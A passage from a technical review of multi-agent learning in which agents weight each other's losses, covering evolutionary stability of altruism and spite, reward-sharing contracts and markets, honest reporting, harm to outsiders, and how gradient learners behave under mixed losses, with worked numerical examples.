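- In Chicken, spite pays. An agent 1 with r below −1/4 defects whatever happens, so agent 2 gives way and agent 1 gets 4. If both agents adopt such a weight, both get 0.

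Economists call actions strategic complements if more of one agent's action makes the other want to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that this distinction determines whether evolution favours altruistic or selfish attitudes. A lemma of Heifetz and colleagues leads to a more general rule. It covers symmetric two-player games with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair of preferences. Under some further conditions, the preference that prevails has the same sign as the product of three quantities:

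1. the effect of the other agent's action on one's own payoff
2. the effect of the other agent's action on what one gains by raising one's own action
3. the effect of a stronger preference on one's incentive to raise one's own action.

When the preference is a weight on the other agent's payoff, the third quantity is the effect of one's own action on that payoff. By symmetry it equals the first, so their product is positive, and the product of all three has the same sign as the second. The second is positive for complements, which therefore favour altruism, and negative for substitutes, which favour spite.

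Subtracting x1x2 from both losses in the continuous dilemma makes the actions complements, because cooperating now adds less to an agent's loss when the other agent cooperates. With weight r on agent 2's loss, agent 1 then plays x1 = r/(1 + r) + x2/2. If agent 2 is selfish, agent 1's best weight is r = 1, which leads to x1 = 2/3 and x2 = 1/3. Compared with both being selfish, agent 1's loss falls from 1 to 2/3 and agent 2's from 1 to 0, so both gain, but the selfish agent gains more. If both agents choose their weights, they settle on r = 1/2 and a loss of 1/9 each. With r = 1 they would both have a loss of 0, but either could then do better by slightly lowering its weight.

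For substitutes, suppose two firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Selfish firms produce 4 each and earn 16 each. A firm known to have r = −1 produces 6 whatever its rival does, so the rival cuts its output to 3. The spiteful firm then earns 18 and the rival 9. If both firms choose their weights, they settle on r = −1/3, produce 4.5 each and earn 13.5 each. Choosing weights freely can therefore leave agents worse off than if they had all stayed selfish. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* also finds spite to be stable for a large range of parameters in a model with quadratic payoffs.

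Agents don't have to calculate these weights, because in this literature agents multiply when their preferences earn them higher original payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues prove that such a population converges to a single preference if, in the game of choosing preferences, repeatedly deleting dominated choices leaves only one. They also report, from a companion paper, that some degree of almost any bias benefits the agent who has it in almost every game, which makes the continuous dilemma an exception.

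The models restrict agents' strategies, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that the case for altruism or spite can fail without this restriction. In the two-firm example, a firm with r = −1 always produces 6, so an owner who could commit to producing 6 would earn the same 18 without any spite.

### Why others must see the preference

If agent 2 cannot see agent 1's weight, it cannot react to it, so the indirect effect disappears and only the increase in agent 1's own loss remains. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when agents don't know each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove a broader version for two-player games. A stable outcome must be efficient if agents can observe preferences, and a Nash equilibrium of the original game if they cannot.

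In a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S of 5, 4, 2 and 0, an agent with r = 1/2 wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If weights are visible, two such agents can cooperate and get 4 each, and either of them will defect against a selfish agent, so both get 2. Having r = 1/2 then never lowers an agent's own payoff and sometimes raises it. If weights are hidden, a selfish agent can pass for an altruist and get 5 while its partner gets 0. The running prisoner's dilemma has no such conditional cooperators, because its two thresholds coincide.

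The efficiency result is compatible with firms settling on mutual spite because Dekel and colleagues allow any preference over outcomes, not just a fixed weight on the rival's payoff. Among spiteful firms, a newcomer could have preferences that lead it to produce less when it meets its own kind and to act like the other firms otherwise. No single weight r produces that behaviour. Restricting agents to a mixing matrix therefore gives up some of the benefit of visible preferences.

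Agents often can't fully see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues extend their method to agents who see each other's preferences only some of the time, and to agents who can give up some payoff to signal them. Agents that act through computer programs could in principle learn more about each other. Willis and colleagues mention proposals in which agents submit programs to act for them, and each program can inspect or simulate the others before it acts.

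Agents may also choose whom to play with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither purely selfish nor purely efficient preferences need prevail in this setting. When preferences are hidden, those that keep their advantage combine efficiency with parochialism, a selfishness on behalf of one's own group that helps similar agents pair up. The combination is nonlinear, so a matrix of constants cannot express it.

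### Contracts that share rewards

A contract removes an agent's risk of being the only one to put weight on others' losses, because it can be written to take effect only if everyone signs. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a contract to pass on slightly more than a quarter of each reward raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3, so signing is in both agents' interest.

Even a one-sided promise can leave both agents better off than mutual defection. Suppose agent 1 commits to giving agent 2 slightly more than a third of its reward and gets no promise in return. Agent 2's relative weight on agent 1's reward is now above 1/3, so it cooperates. Agent 1 has no stake in agent 2's reward, so it defects. Agent 1 receives 4 and agent 2 receives 0 before the transfer, and they have about 2.67 and 1.33 after it.

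In Chicken, signing is not always rational. Willis and colleagues point out that a player who expects the other to cooperate without a contract can defect and get 4, while the contract would give it 3. If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, defecting without a contract is worth 4p, so the player should refuse to sign when p is above 3/4. If both players are that confident, they will both refuse, defect and get 0. This reasoning has little force in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish opponent has no reason to cooperate without a contract.

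Larger groups face a further problem if the contract can take effect without everyone. In the symmetrical three-player dilemma, two players can sign a contract that makes both of them cooperate, which raises their payoffs from 1 to 1.5 each. But the player who stays out gets 4, more than the 3 it would get by joining, so each player would prefer to be the one who holds out. A clause that cancels the contract unless all three sign solves this, because a refusal then leaves everyone with 1.

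Something must also enforce the promises. Willis and colleagues suggest courts for people and companies, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. Reputation may be enough in some settings.

### A market in reward shares

Agents could instead trade their way to the weights. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, trained pairs of reinforcement-learning agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one defects. They compared several ways of sharing:

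| Arrangement | What the agents learned | Total reward per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | both defect | −4 |
| Rewards always split equally | both cooperate | −2 |
| Each round, rewards are split if both agents choose to share | both defect | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | both cooperate, after a long detour | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | both cooperate | −2 |

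Free choice failed because an agent could refuse to share and defect in the same round, which earns 0 instead of −1 against a partner that shares and cooperates. In the trading versions, shares carry over from round to round, and a trade goes through only if both agents want it. An agent that has sold half of its reward cannot buy it back without the other agent's consent, so the trade works as a binding commitment.

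Learning was still slow. With 50% blocks, the agents first drifted towards mutual defection. With 10% blocks, they seemed to defect unless they held about 40% of their own reward and 60% of the other's. By the formula for two-player games, they could have kept just under 2/3 of their own reward and still cooperated. The experiment shows that independent learners can find a cooperative arrangement, but not that they find the one that lets them keep the most of their own reward.

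All shares in this market have the same price, so agents swap them one for one. That is reasonable when the players are alike. If one player's rewards are three times as large as the other's, that player gives away much more than it receives in a one-for-one swap. Kölle and colleagues name fair pricing as part of the hardest challenge for the method. Willis and colleagues prefer contracts partly because agents can then donate shares without valuing them.

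### Paying or stealing

Giving another agent part of a reward helps that agent, but giving it part of a positive loss makes it worse off. Gemp and colleagues call the second case stealing, and in their scheme an agent with a positive loss is in effect deciding whom to steal from.

Suppose that agent 1 in the continuous dilemma assigns half of its loss to agent 2, which keeps all of its own. Agent 2 now has r = 1/2 and plays 1/3, while agent 1 still plays 0. The total loss falls from 2 to about 1.56. But agent 1 bears only 0.22 of it, while agent 2 bears 1.33, up from 1, so agent 2 would refuse this arrangement if it could.

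If neither agent can refuse, the improvement may disappear. Once agent 2 has handed over its whole loss, agent 1's best choice is to do the same. Each then minimises only the other's loss, both play 1, and the total loss returns to 2.

Transferring part of a loss to another agent takes reward from that agent if the loss is positive and gives it reward if the loss is negative, so the direction depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 5 from every loss in the example doesn't change how the agents play, but the selfish outcome now gives each agent a loss of −4, or a reward of 4. If agent 1 assigns half of this new loss to agent 2, agent 1 ends up with a reward of about 2.28 and agent 2 with 6.17, so agent 1 gives away more than it gains from agent 2's cooperation. Willis and colleagues write that losses transfer "in the same way" as rewards. They are right about the algebra and the incentives,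 but which agents will agree to the transfer depends on where zero is set.

A fixed side payment can correct this without changing how either agent plays. On the original scale, agent 1 could take on a fixed amount, 0.5, of agent 2's loss if agent 2 accepted half of agent 1's loss in return. Agent 1 would then bear 0.72 and agent 2 would bear 0.83, so both would do better than at 1.

Gemp and colleagues regard a negotiation phase, in which agents can opt in or out, as the essential missing part of a market. They describe an exchange in which the agent that hands over its loss gets immediate relief, and the agent that receives it gets a signal it can use to learn how to help. They also tried the reverse, letting agents choose to take on others' losses, but dropped it after it made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

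### Cooperators and mavericks

Gemp and colleagues prove that, in their many-player version of the continuous dilemma, agents who reject the weights ("mavericks") do not exploit those who accept them, contrary to what one might expect. They assume that the agents who use D3C end up minimising their combined loss, while the mavericks defect.

In that game, each player chooses a separate level of cooperation towards every other player. Each player wants the others to cooperate with it but defect against one another. With three players, each has a loss of 2 if all defect. In a second case, players 1 and 2 cooperate while player 3 defects.

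1. Players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other at level 1/2, as in the two-player game. This gives each of them a loss of 1/4 + 1/4.
2. Neither cooperates with player 3, because that would raise both of their losses and help only player 3.
3. Player 3 doesn't cooperate with them either, which adds 1 to each cooperator's loss and brings it to 1.5.
4. Player 3 loses 1 for each player that defects against it and another 1/4 + 1/4 because the other two cooperate with each other. Its loss is 2.5.

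Player 3 would have a loss of only 1.33 if it joined and all three minimised their total loss. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on special features of the game. Changing the losses slightly gives the following comparison, in which everyone still has a loss of 2 if all three are selfish.

| How cooperation works | Each cooperator | The maverick | Each player if all cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
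| Aimed at one player, harms the third (original game) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Aimed at one player, no effect on the third | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| One level of cooperation that benefits everyone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

When players can choose whom they cooperate with, they can exclude a maverick that doesn't adopt the weights, and it does worse than they do. In the original game, the harm to third parties leaves the maverick even worse off than if everyone had defected. When cooperation benefits everyone, as clean air does, the maverick does best and has no reason to adopt the weights.

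The proposition also requires the cooperators to ignore the maverick's loss. If players 1 and 2 in the original game care equally about all three losses, they cooperate at level 1/3 with everyone, including player 3. Each of them then has a loss of 1.78, while the maverick has a loss of 1.11, which is also less than it would have by cooperating. The proposition is therefore reversed when the cooperators care about everyone's losses equally, even in the game for which Gemp and colleagues proved it.

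### Common units and honest reports

Adding up losses requires a common unit. Money or timber can serve as one, but one agent's delay is harder to compare with another's risk of damage. If agent 2's loss is measured in minutes instead of hours, the same matrix entry gives it sixty times the influence.

A game from Gemp and colleagues shows how much can depend on the scale at which losses are recorded. Agent 1's loss is x1² and agent 2's is x2² − 1.1x1². Their sum is x2² − 0.1x1², so agents with equal concern for both losses would raise x1 without limit, increasing agent 1's loss to reduce agent 2's. If agent 1's true loss is 2x1², twice the recorded value, the correct sum is x2² + 0.9x1², and the best choice is x1 = 0.

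Even with a common unit, an agent may gain by lying about its loss. Suppose both agents in the continuous dilemma have r = 1 but must rely on each other's reports. If agent 2 reports three times its true loss, agent 1 behaves as if it had r = 3 and plays 3/4. Agent 2's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and agent 1's rises to 0.81. If both triple their reports, each has a loss of 0.625. As both exaggerate more, each loss approaches 1, the same as under selfish play.

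Contracts create the opposite temptation, because an agent that has to hand over a quarter of its reward can keep more by hiding some of it. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that hides half its reward gives away only an eighth of the true amount. The recipient keeps 3/4 of its own reward, so its relative weight on the other agent's reward falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If the recipient finds out, it will go back to defecting.

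Gemp and colleagues cite a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite from 1983 as a limit on what any such scheme can achieve. In their summary, no mechanism can guarantee all four of the following at once:

- the group reaches the best total outcome
- the budget balances
- every agent wants to take part
- the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium.

The original theorem is narrower than this summary. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them and who can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. The seller has a reason to overstate the item's value and the buyer to understate it, so some worthwhile trades fail. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best scheme produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. The contract in the running prisoner's dilemma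 meets all four conditions because both agents know all the payoffs, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem becomes relevant when agents have to report their losses.

A group can get honest reports if it gives up budget balance. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism taxes each agent according to how its report affects the others, but the group must then discard the money. Gemp and colleagues keep exact budget balance in D3C and aim to meet the other three conditions approximately.

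### Harm to outsiders

The maverick could have joined the cooperators, but other people affected by an agreement may not be able to join it. For example, if two competing firms put weight on each other's profits, their customers pay more.

Firms could acquire such weights through common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in both. An investor with equal stakes in two firms cares about their joint profit, so managers who serve that investor would set r = 1. If only some of the shareholders held both firms, r would be lower. Economists disagree about how strongly common ownership affects prices, but the effect of the weights is easy to calculate for the two firms above.

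| Relative weight of both firms | Total output | Price | Total profit | Buyers' surplus | Profit plus surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| 0 (selfish) | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 1/2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

With r = 1 the firms act as a monopoly. Their total profit rises by 4 and the buyers lose 14. Of the weights in the table, r = 1 is the best for the firms but the worst when the buyers' losses are also counted. When each firm chooses its own weight, the firms become spiteful toward each other. They then earn 5 less than selfish firms do, and the buyers gain 8.5.

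## How gradient learners behave on mixed losses

Once the weights are set, each agent learns to play the mixed game by taking many small steps rather than by solving for an equilibrium. Each step would lower the agent's own mixed loss if the other agents didn't change their strategies. But the others are changing theirs too, so the agents may learn slowly, settle on a poor equilibrium, or circle around a good one without reaching it.

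In each step, agent i replaces its strategy x_i with

x_i − η(A_1i ∂f_1/∂x_i + A_2i ∂f_2/∂x_i + … + A_ni ∂f_n/∂x_i).

Here η is a small step size, and ∂f_j/∂x_i is the slope of agent j's loss as agent i's strategy changes. A selfish agent uses only the slope of its own loss, and putting weight on other agents' losses adds their slopes to the update.

### Slow learning near the threshold

In the running prisoner's dilemma, an agent with weight 1 on its own loss and r on the other's changes its probability of cooperating by η(3r − 1) in each step. It moves toward cooperation when r is above 1/3 and toward defection when r is below 1/3, and it learns slowly near that threshold. With η = 0.01, an agent needs 50 steps to go from certain defection to certain cooperation at r = 1, 200 steps at r = 1/2 and 5,000 at r = 0.34. After 1,000 steps at r = 0.34, it would still defect 80% of the time, and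 an experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the weight was too small to produce cooperation.

Most learning programs adjust a number θ and convert it to a probability with a softmax function, which for two actions is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope for θ is the slope for p multiplied by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the agent is almost certain of its action. An agent with r = 1/2 that starts with a 1% chance of cooperating reaches 50% in about 100 steps if it adjusts p directly. If it adjusts θ, it needs about 21,600 steps, or about 2,700 if it starts at 10%. Agents that have learned to defect can therefore take a long time to respond to new weights.

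### Which equilibrium the agents reach

*SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds on a theorem of Singh, Kearns and Mansour about gradient learners in two-player, two-action games. If the learners take very small steps, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for any payoffs, so it also covers mixed losses, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

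That depends on where they start. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. In the Stag Hunt with T, R, P and S of 3, 4, 1 and 0, agent 1 changes its probability of cooperating by η times (2 + 2r)p2 − (1 − 2r), and agent 2 does the same with p1. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks, while their average moves away from the critical value (1 − 2r)/(2 + 2r). If the average starts above this value, both agents end up cooperating. If they start with random probabilities, drawn uniformly, they cooperate this often:

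| Relative weight of both agents | Critical average | Starts that lead to cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0 (selfish) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

A weight far below the dominance threshold of 1/2 therefore removes most of the risk of mutual defection, at least for this kind of learner.

When a mixed game has the structure of Chicken, the gap between the agents' probabilities of cooperating grows as they learn. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and r = 1/2, gradient learners reach the equilibrium in which both randomise only if they start with exactly equal probabilities. Otherwise, the agent that starts out more cooperative ends up cooperating while the other defects.

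Basin sizes also indicate how often learners reach the bad equilibria in the worst-case theorems. Suppose the two drivers with private detours of length k each learn a probability of taking their direct road. The share of starting points that lead to the swapped state, where both take detours, is ((1 + r − k)/(1 + r))²/2, provided that k is at most 1 + r. Compared with selfishness, full altruism raises this share from zero to 1/32 (about 3%) when k = 1.5, and from 12.5% to 28% when k = 0.5. At k = 1 + r, where the ratio to the best total is worst, the share is zero, so learners from random starts almost never reach the worst case.

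### Weights as learning rates

In the continuous dilemma, agents choose a degree of cooperation between 0 and 1. The slope of agent 1's mixed loss is 2(A_11 + A_21)(x1 − x1*), where x1* is its equilibrium strategy, so each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the agent's distance from equilibrium by 1 − 2η(A_11 + A_21). The speed of convergence therefore depends on the sum of the two weights, although the equilibrium depends only on their ratio.

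Under budget balance, the column sums of the matrix add up to the number of agents, so a matrix that speeds up one agent must slow down another. With the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the column sums are 1.5 and 0.5. After ten steps with η = 0.1, agent 1 has covered 97% of the distance to its equilibrium strategy and agent 2 only 65%. The gap in speed is much larger with the rows (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), which approximate one selfish agent and one altruist. Agent 1 then halves its distance in fewer than two steps, while agent 2 needs about 346.

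Weights can also be too large. Adding up a hundred agents' losses instead of averaging them makes every step a hundred times as long. In the continuous dilemma, learning overshoots and diverges if η times the column sum exceeds 1. Kwon and colleagues compare such changes of scale to a separate learning rate for each agent, as in the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the slope, so the scale of the weights has little effect on agents that use it.

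Negative weights can make learning unstable. If actions had no limits, an agent with r = −1/2 would settle at x1* = −1. Once r falls below −1, spite outweighs self-concern, A_11 + A_21 is negative, and x1* becomes the point where the agent's mixed loss is highest, so learning pushes the agent away from it. The limits on actions in the actual game hide this instability, because x1* is above 1 and the agent moves down to 0.

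Altruism can also destabilise learning. In Gemp and colleagues' game, agent 1 chooses x1 and has loss x1², while agent 2 chooses x2 and has loss x2² − 1.1x1². If agent 1 is selfish, gradient descent takes x1 to 0. If it gives agent 2's loss a weight of r relative to its own, the slope of its mixed loss with respect to x1 is 2x1(1 − 1.1r). When r is above 10/11, the slope changes sign, and gradient descent moves x1 away from 0 without limit.

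Gemp and colleagues prove that neither problem occurs in a certain class of games with unlimited actions. In every agent's loss, the second derivative with respect to each strategy must be positive and larger than the combined cross-derivatives, which measure how the slope for that strategy changes when the other strategies change. Then any fixed matrix of nonnegative weights gives a single equilibrium that learners converge to from every starting point, as long as every agent has some loss to minimise. The continuous dilemma's losses meet this condition. The last example's losses don't, because the second derivative of agent 2's loss with respect to x1 is −2.2.

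### Equal concern and local optima

Whether agents circle around an equilibrium depends on the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column k measures how agent i's slope changes when agent k changes its strategy. Its eigenvalues describe how small deviations from an equilibrium grow or shrink, and the agents spiral if an eigenvalue has a nonzero imaginary part.

If all agents put equal weight on everyone's losses, they all descend the same function, the total loss, so sufficiently small steps never raise it. The effect of agent 2's strategy on agent 1's gradient also equals the effect of agent 1's strategy on agent 2's gradient, which makes the Jacobian symmetric. Its eigenvalues are therefore real, so the agents don't circle.

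Gemp and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated election between two parties of two candidates each. If each candidate minimises their own party's average loss, the Jacobian has eigenvalues with an imaginary part one eighth the size of the real part, because the parties still compete. If all four minimise the total loss, the imaginary part disappears, but the parties no longer compete.

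Equal concern still leaves local optima. In the game where two agents share a total loss of 0 if they pick the same action and −0.75 or −1 if they pick different ones, let p and q be the agents' probabilities of picking the first action. The total loss is

−0.75p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q.

Following the slope downward, p changes in proportion to 0.75 − 1.75q and q in proportion to 1 − 1.75p. Both stop at p = 4/7 and q = 3/7, but this point is a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. To find the basins:

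1. Subtracting one rate from the other shows that the difference p − q moves away from 1/7 at a rate proportional to its distance from 1/7.
2. If p − q starts above 1/7, the agents therefore end at p = 1 and q = 0, with a loss of −0.75. If it starts below 1/7, they reach −1.
3. In the square of possible starts, the region where p − q exceeds 1/7 is a triangle with two sides of length 6/7. Its area is 18/49.

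Agents with uniformly random starts therefore reach the worse optimum about 37% of the time. Gemp and colleagues give 3/7, or about 43%, which would be right if one agent learned much faster than the other. A fast agent 1 would commit to its first action whenever q was below 3/7, before q had time to change. The basin would be the same size if agent 2 were the fast one. Since weights act as learning rates, two matrices with the same equilibria can lead agents to different equilibria.

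### Cycling in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the agents' losses always add to zero. Kwon and colleagues use the example l1 = x1x2 and l2 = −x1x2, whose only equilibrium is x1 = x2 = 0. Selfish gradient learners circle this equilibrium.

If the agents keep shares a and b of their own losses and pass the rest to each other, agent 1's mixed loss is (a + b − 1)x1x2, and agent 2's is the same with the sign reversed. Mixing therefore only multiplies both losses by s = a + b − 1. The agents circle more slowly if s is between 0 and 1, stop at s = 0, and circle the other way if s is negative. They never get closer to the equilibrium. With finite steps they drift away from it unless s = 0, because each step of size η multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²s²). At η = 0.1, selfish agents (s = 1) double their distance in about 140 steps, and agents with s = 1/2 in about 555.

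The same algebra applies to every two-player zero-sum game, because one agent's loss is always the negative of the other's. Budget-balanced weights can slow or reverse the learning dynamics, but they can't add the damping needed for convergence.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the weights don't have to add up to one, a matrix that changes over time can lead the agents to the equilibrium, but no fixed matrix can. When x1 and x2 are both positive, for example, agent 1's steps bring x1 towards zero and agent 2's steps take x2 away from it. A designer can set agent 2's weights to zero until its steps would bring x2 towards zero. This works by pausing one agent's learning at the right moments, so the agent's motives play no part.

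### Attitudes that respond to results

*Socially-Aware Multiagent Learning* (Xiaohong Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents SA-IGA, an algorithm that adjusts an agent's altruism as it learns. The aim is for SA-IGA agents to cooperate with each other without letting selfish opponents exploit them. Each agent maximises (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the average payoff, where w is between 0 and 1. With two agents, the weight on the other agent's payoff relative to the agent's own is r = w/(2 − w).

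After each round, the agent updates two things:

1. It changes its strategy in the direction that raises its weighted payoff.
2. It raises w if it earned more than the average and lowers w if it earned less.

When two such agents play each other, one is as far above the average as the other is below it. So if they adjust their weights at the same rate, w1 + w2 stays constant until one weight reaches 0 or 1. The rule moves altruism from the poorer agent to the richer one but does little to increase the total.

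Xiaohong Li and colleagues analyze the prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection is stable if both agents have w below 0.4, and mutual cooperation is stable if both have w above 0.8. These values convert to r = 1/4 and r = 2/3, the same thresholds as for fixed weights. They also find equilibria in between, all unstable. The equations imply that agents in this range can keep swapping roles. The defector earns more, becomes more altruistic and starts to cooperate, while the cooperator becomes more selfish and starts to defect.

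The published conditions can be stricter than necessary for other prisoner's dilemmas. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, they require w above 0.8 for stable cooperation, but once both agents cooperate, w above 0.4 is enough to keep cooperation stable.

In simulations, Xiaohong Li and colleagues used a practical version that estimates payoffs from experience, so the agents don't need to know the game or each other's strategies. Pairs learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma from all 20 starting strategies tested, but both agents started with w = 0.85, just above the threshold. In 100 random games in which each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 to 4, the algorithm reached an average total of 7.24, compared with 6.54 for a method designed to find Nash equilibria and 6.50 for an earlier method designed for cooperation.

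Against a selfish opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that started with w = 1 became selfish and ended up defecting. It loses reward while it is still learning but avoids lasting exploitation. Zhang and colleagues extend the practical version to larger groups, where each agent needs to observe only its own reward and the group's average.

### Changing the update instead of the losses

A designer can also keep the losses unchanged and change how agents learn from them. Symplectic gradient adjustment, for example, adds a correction to the agents' gradients based on the part of the Jacobian that makes agents circle. In the game x1x2, the correction is proportional to (x1, x2), so subtracting it in a descent step moves both strategies straight towards zero. With η = 0.1 and a full-strength correction, the agents' distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 9% per step.

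This stops the cycling that mixing cannot stop, but it doesn't make agents cooperate. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Yang Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a two-player public goods game. The total reward was 2.31, compared with 2.32 for ordinary selfish learning and a maximum of 3.

Opponent shaping is more ambitious. An agent predicts how the others will update their strategies and chooses its own partly to influence those updates. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) is the best-known method of this kind. Gemp and colleagues construct a game in which it has no effect:

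f1 = x1² + 1/(x2² + κ)

f2 = x2² + 1/(x1² + κ)

Both strategies lie between 0 and 1, and κ is a small positive constant. Each agent lowers its own loss by reducing its strategy to 0, and when both do this, each has a loss of 1/κ. With κ = 0.1, each loses 10 at this equilibrium but would lose only 1.9 if both played about 0.95. The price of anarchy is therefore about 5.3. Gemp and colleagues state it as 1/κ, which would be 10, but their losses give 1/(κ(2 − κ)).

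Shaping fails because agent 2's slope is 2x2, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 can predict agent 2's next step perfectly but cannot change it. The relevant cross-derivatives are also zero in the continuous dilemma and in a single play of the running prisoner's dilemma.

Mixing doesn't depend on cross-derivatives, because it changes what the other agent wants. With relative weight r, the slope of agent 1's mixed loss is

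2x1(1 − r/(x1² + κ)²).

If r is above κ², agents that start anywhere above 0 settle where x1² + κ = √r. With κ = 0.1, this happens for any weight r above 0.01. At r = 0.04 each agent's loss falls from 10 to 5.1, at r = 1/4 it falls to 2.4, and at r = 1 it reaches the optimum of 1.9. However, an agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there, since the slope there is zero.

In repeated games, a strategy can respond to the other player's past moves, so agents have more ways to influence each other. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows that selfish learners can sometimes reach cooperation without mixing or shaping. It studies a large population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent adjusts how likely it is to cooperate after each of its opponent's possible moves. Pairs of such learners typically end up defecting, but a population can escape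 mutual defection if its members learn at different rates. In simulations, a little random noise had a similar effect when everyone learned at the same rate.

### Combining individual and group gradients

Two recent methods compute a gradient for the agent's own objective and another for the group's, then combine them by a rule that changes during learning. Yang Li and colleagues call theirs altruistic gradient adjustment. Each agent follows its part of

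ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c),

where ξ_c contains the slopes of the total loss, ξ contains each agent's slope of its own loss, and H_c is the table of second derivatives of the total loss. Without the last term, this would be ordinary mixing with r = 1/(1 + λ) when λ is positive. The last term pulls the agents towards points where the total loss is flat. Such points can be maxima or saddles as well as minima, so the method switches the sign of λ according to the local slopes and curvature.

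The continuous dilemma shows why the sign of λ matters. With a fixed λ = 100, two agents with equal strategies would stop at about 0.444, slightly short of the group's optimum of 1/2. The sign rule makes λ negative between 4/9 and 1/2, so the agents continue to the optimum. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the total loss has no curvature if agents adjust their probabilities directly, so the last term vanishes. Every λ then satisfies the sign rule, including values above 2, which lead to defection.

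Yang Li and colleagues prove that, near a stable point, the adjustment turns each step closer to the direction of the curvature term. This is weaker than a proof that agents will reach the point. Their experiments gave good results:

- In the public goods game, the method reached a total reward of 2.90 after at most 100 steps, compared with 2.81 for agents that followed the group's gradient alone. The group's gradient always favours contributing more in this game, so the difference probably reflects speed and not a better destination.
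- In Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, the total reward was about 56% higher than with the next best method.
- In a StarCraft II battle in which each unit earned rewards for the damage it did, the team won 93% of its games. The next best method won about 69%.

The last two comparisons used only three training runs per method. In Cleanup, the new method's group objective also included an equality term, which the paper describes for only one of the competing methods. Some of the gain may therefore come from the objective rather than the update rule. Each step of the new method took 2.7 times as long as a selfish one in the public goods game, but the method needed about a third as many steps.

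Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, propose a rule called FCGrad that gives more attention to fairness:

1. If the individual and group gradients point in broadly the same direction, the agent follows a weighted average of them.
2. If they conflict, the agent compares its own expected reward with the group's average.
3. It follows the gradient of whichever is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other.

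Kim and Sycara prove that a small step of this kind lowers neither the agent's own reward nor the group's average. The proof considers one agent's update at a time, so an agent can still lose reward when several learn at once. For example, a step by agent 2 that raises its own reward by three points and lowers agent 1's by one still raises the average.

They also prove that the gap between individual and average rewards closes if conflicts keep recurring. This conclusion fails in the running prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has only one number to adjust, so its two gradients point in opposite directions, and removing the conflicting part leaves nothing. If the agents start with cooperation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they stay there, with rewards of 0.8 and 3.2. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that some part of the gradient remains. Neural networks have many adjustable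 numbers, which makes a complete standstill much less likely.

The experiments included a direct comparison with fixed weights. Kim and Sycara changed three games to make fairness harder. In one, an agent loses 2 points when the other agent collects a coin of its colour, and 15 of every 16 coins are green. In the other two, Cleanup and Harvest, some agents start closer to the apples. Apples in Harvest regrow more slowly if agents pick too many. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards, which is 0 when all rewards are equal.

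| Learning rule | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward only | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Group's average reward only | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Fixed weights | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Altruistic gradient adjustment | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| FCGrad | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The fixed weights correspond to r = 1/3 in Coins, about 0.37 in Cleanup and 1/2 in Harvest. They accounted for most of the improvement in equality in Coins and Cleanup, and FCGrad added a smaller gain. In Harvest, rewards under fixed weights were no more equal than under selfish learning. FCGrad also matched the average reward of purely group-minded agents in Cleanup, so its greater equality there did not lower the group's average reward relative to theirs.

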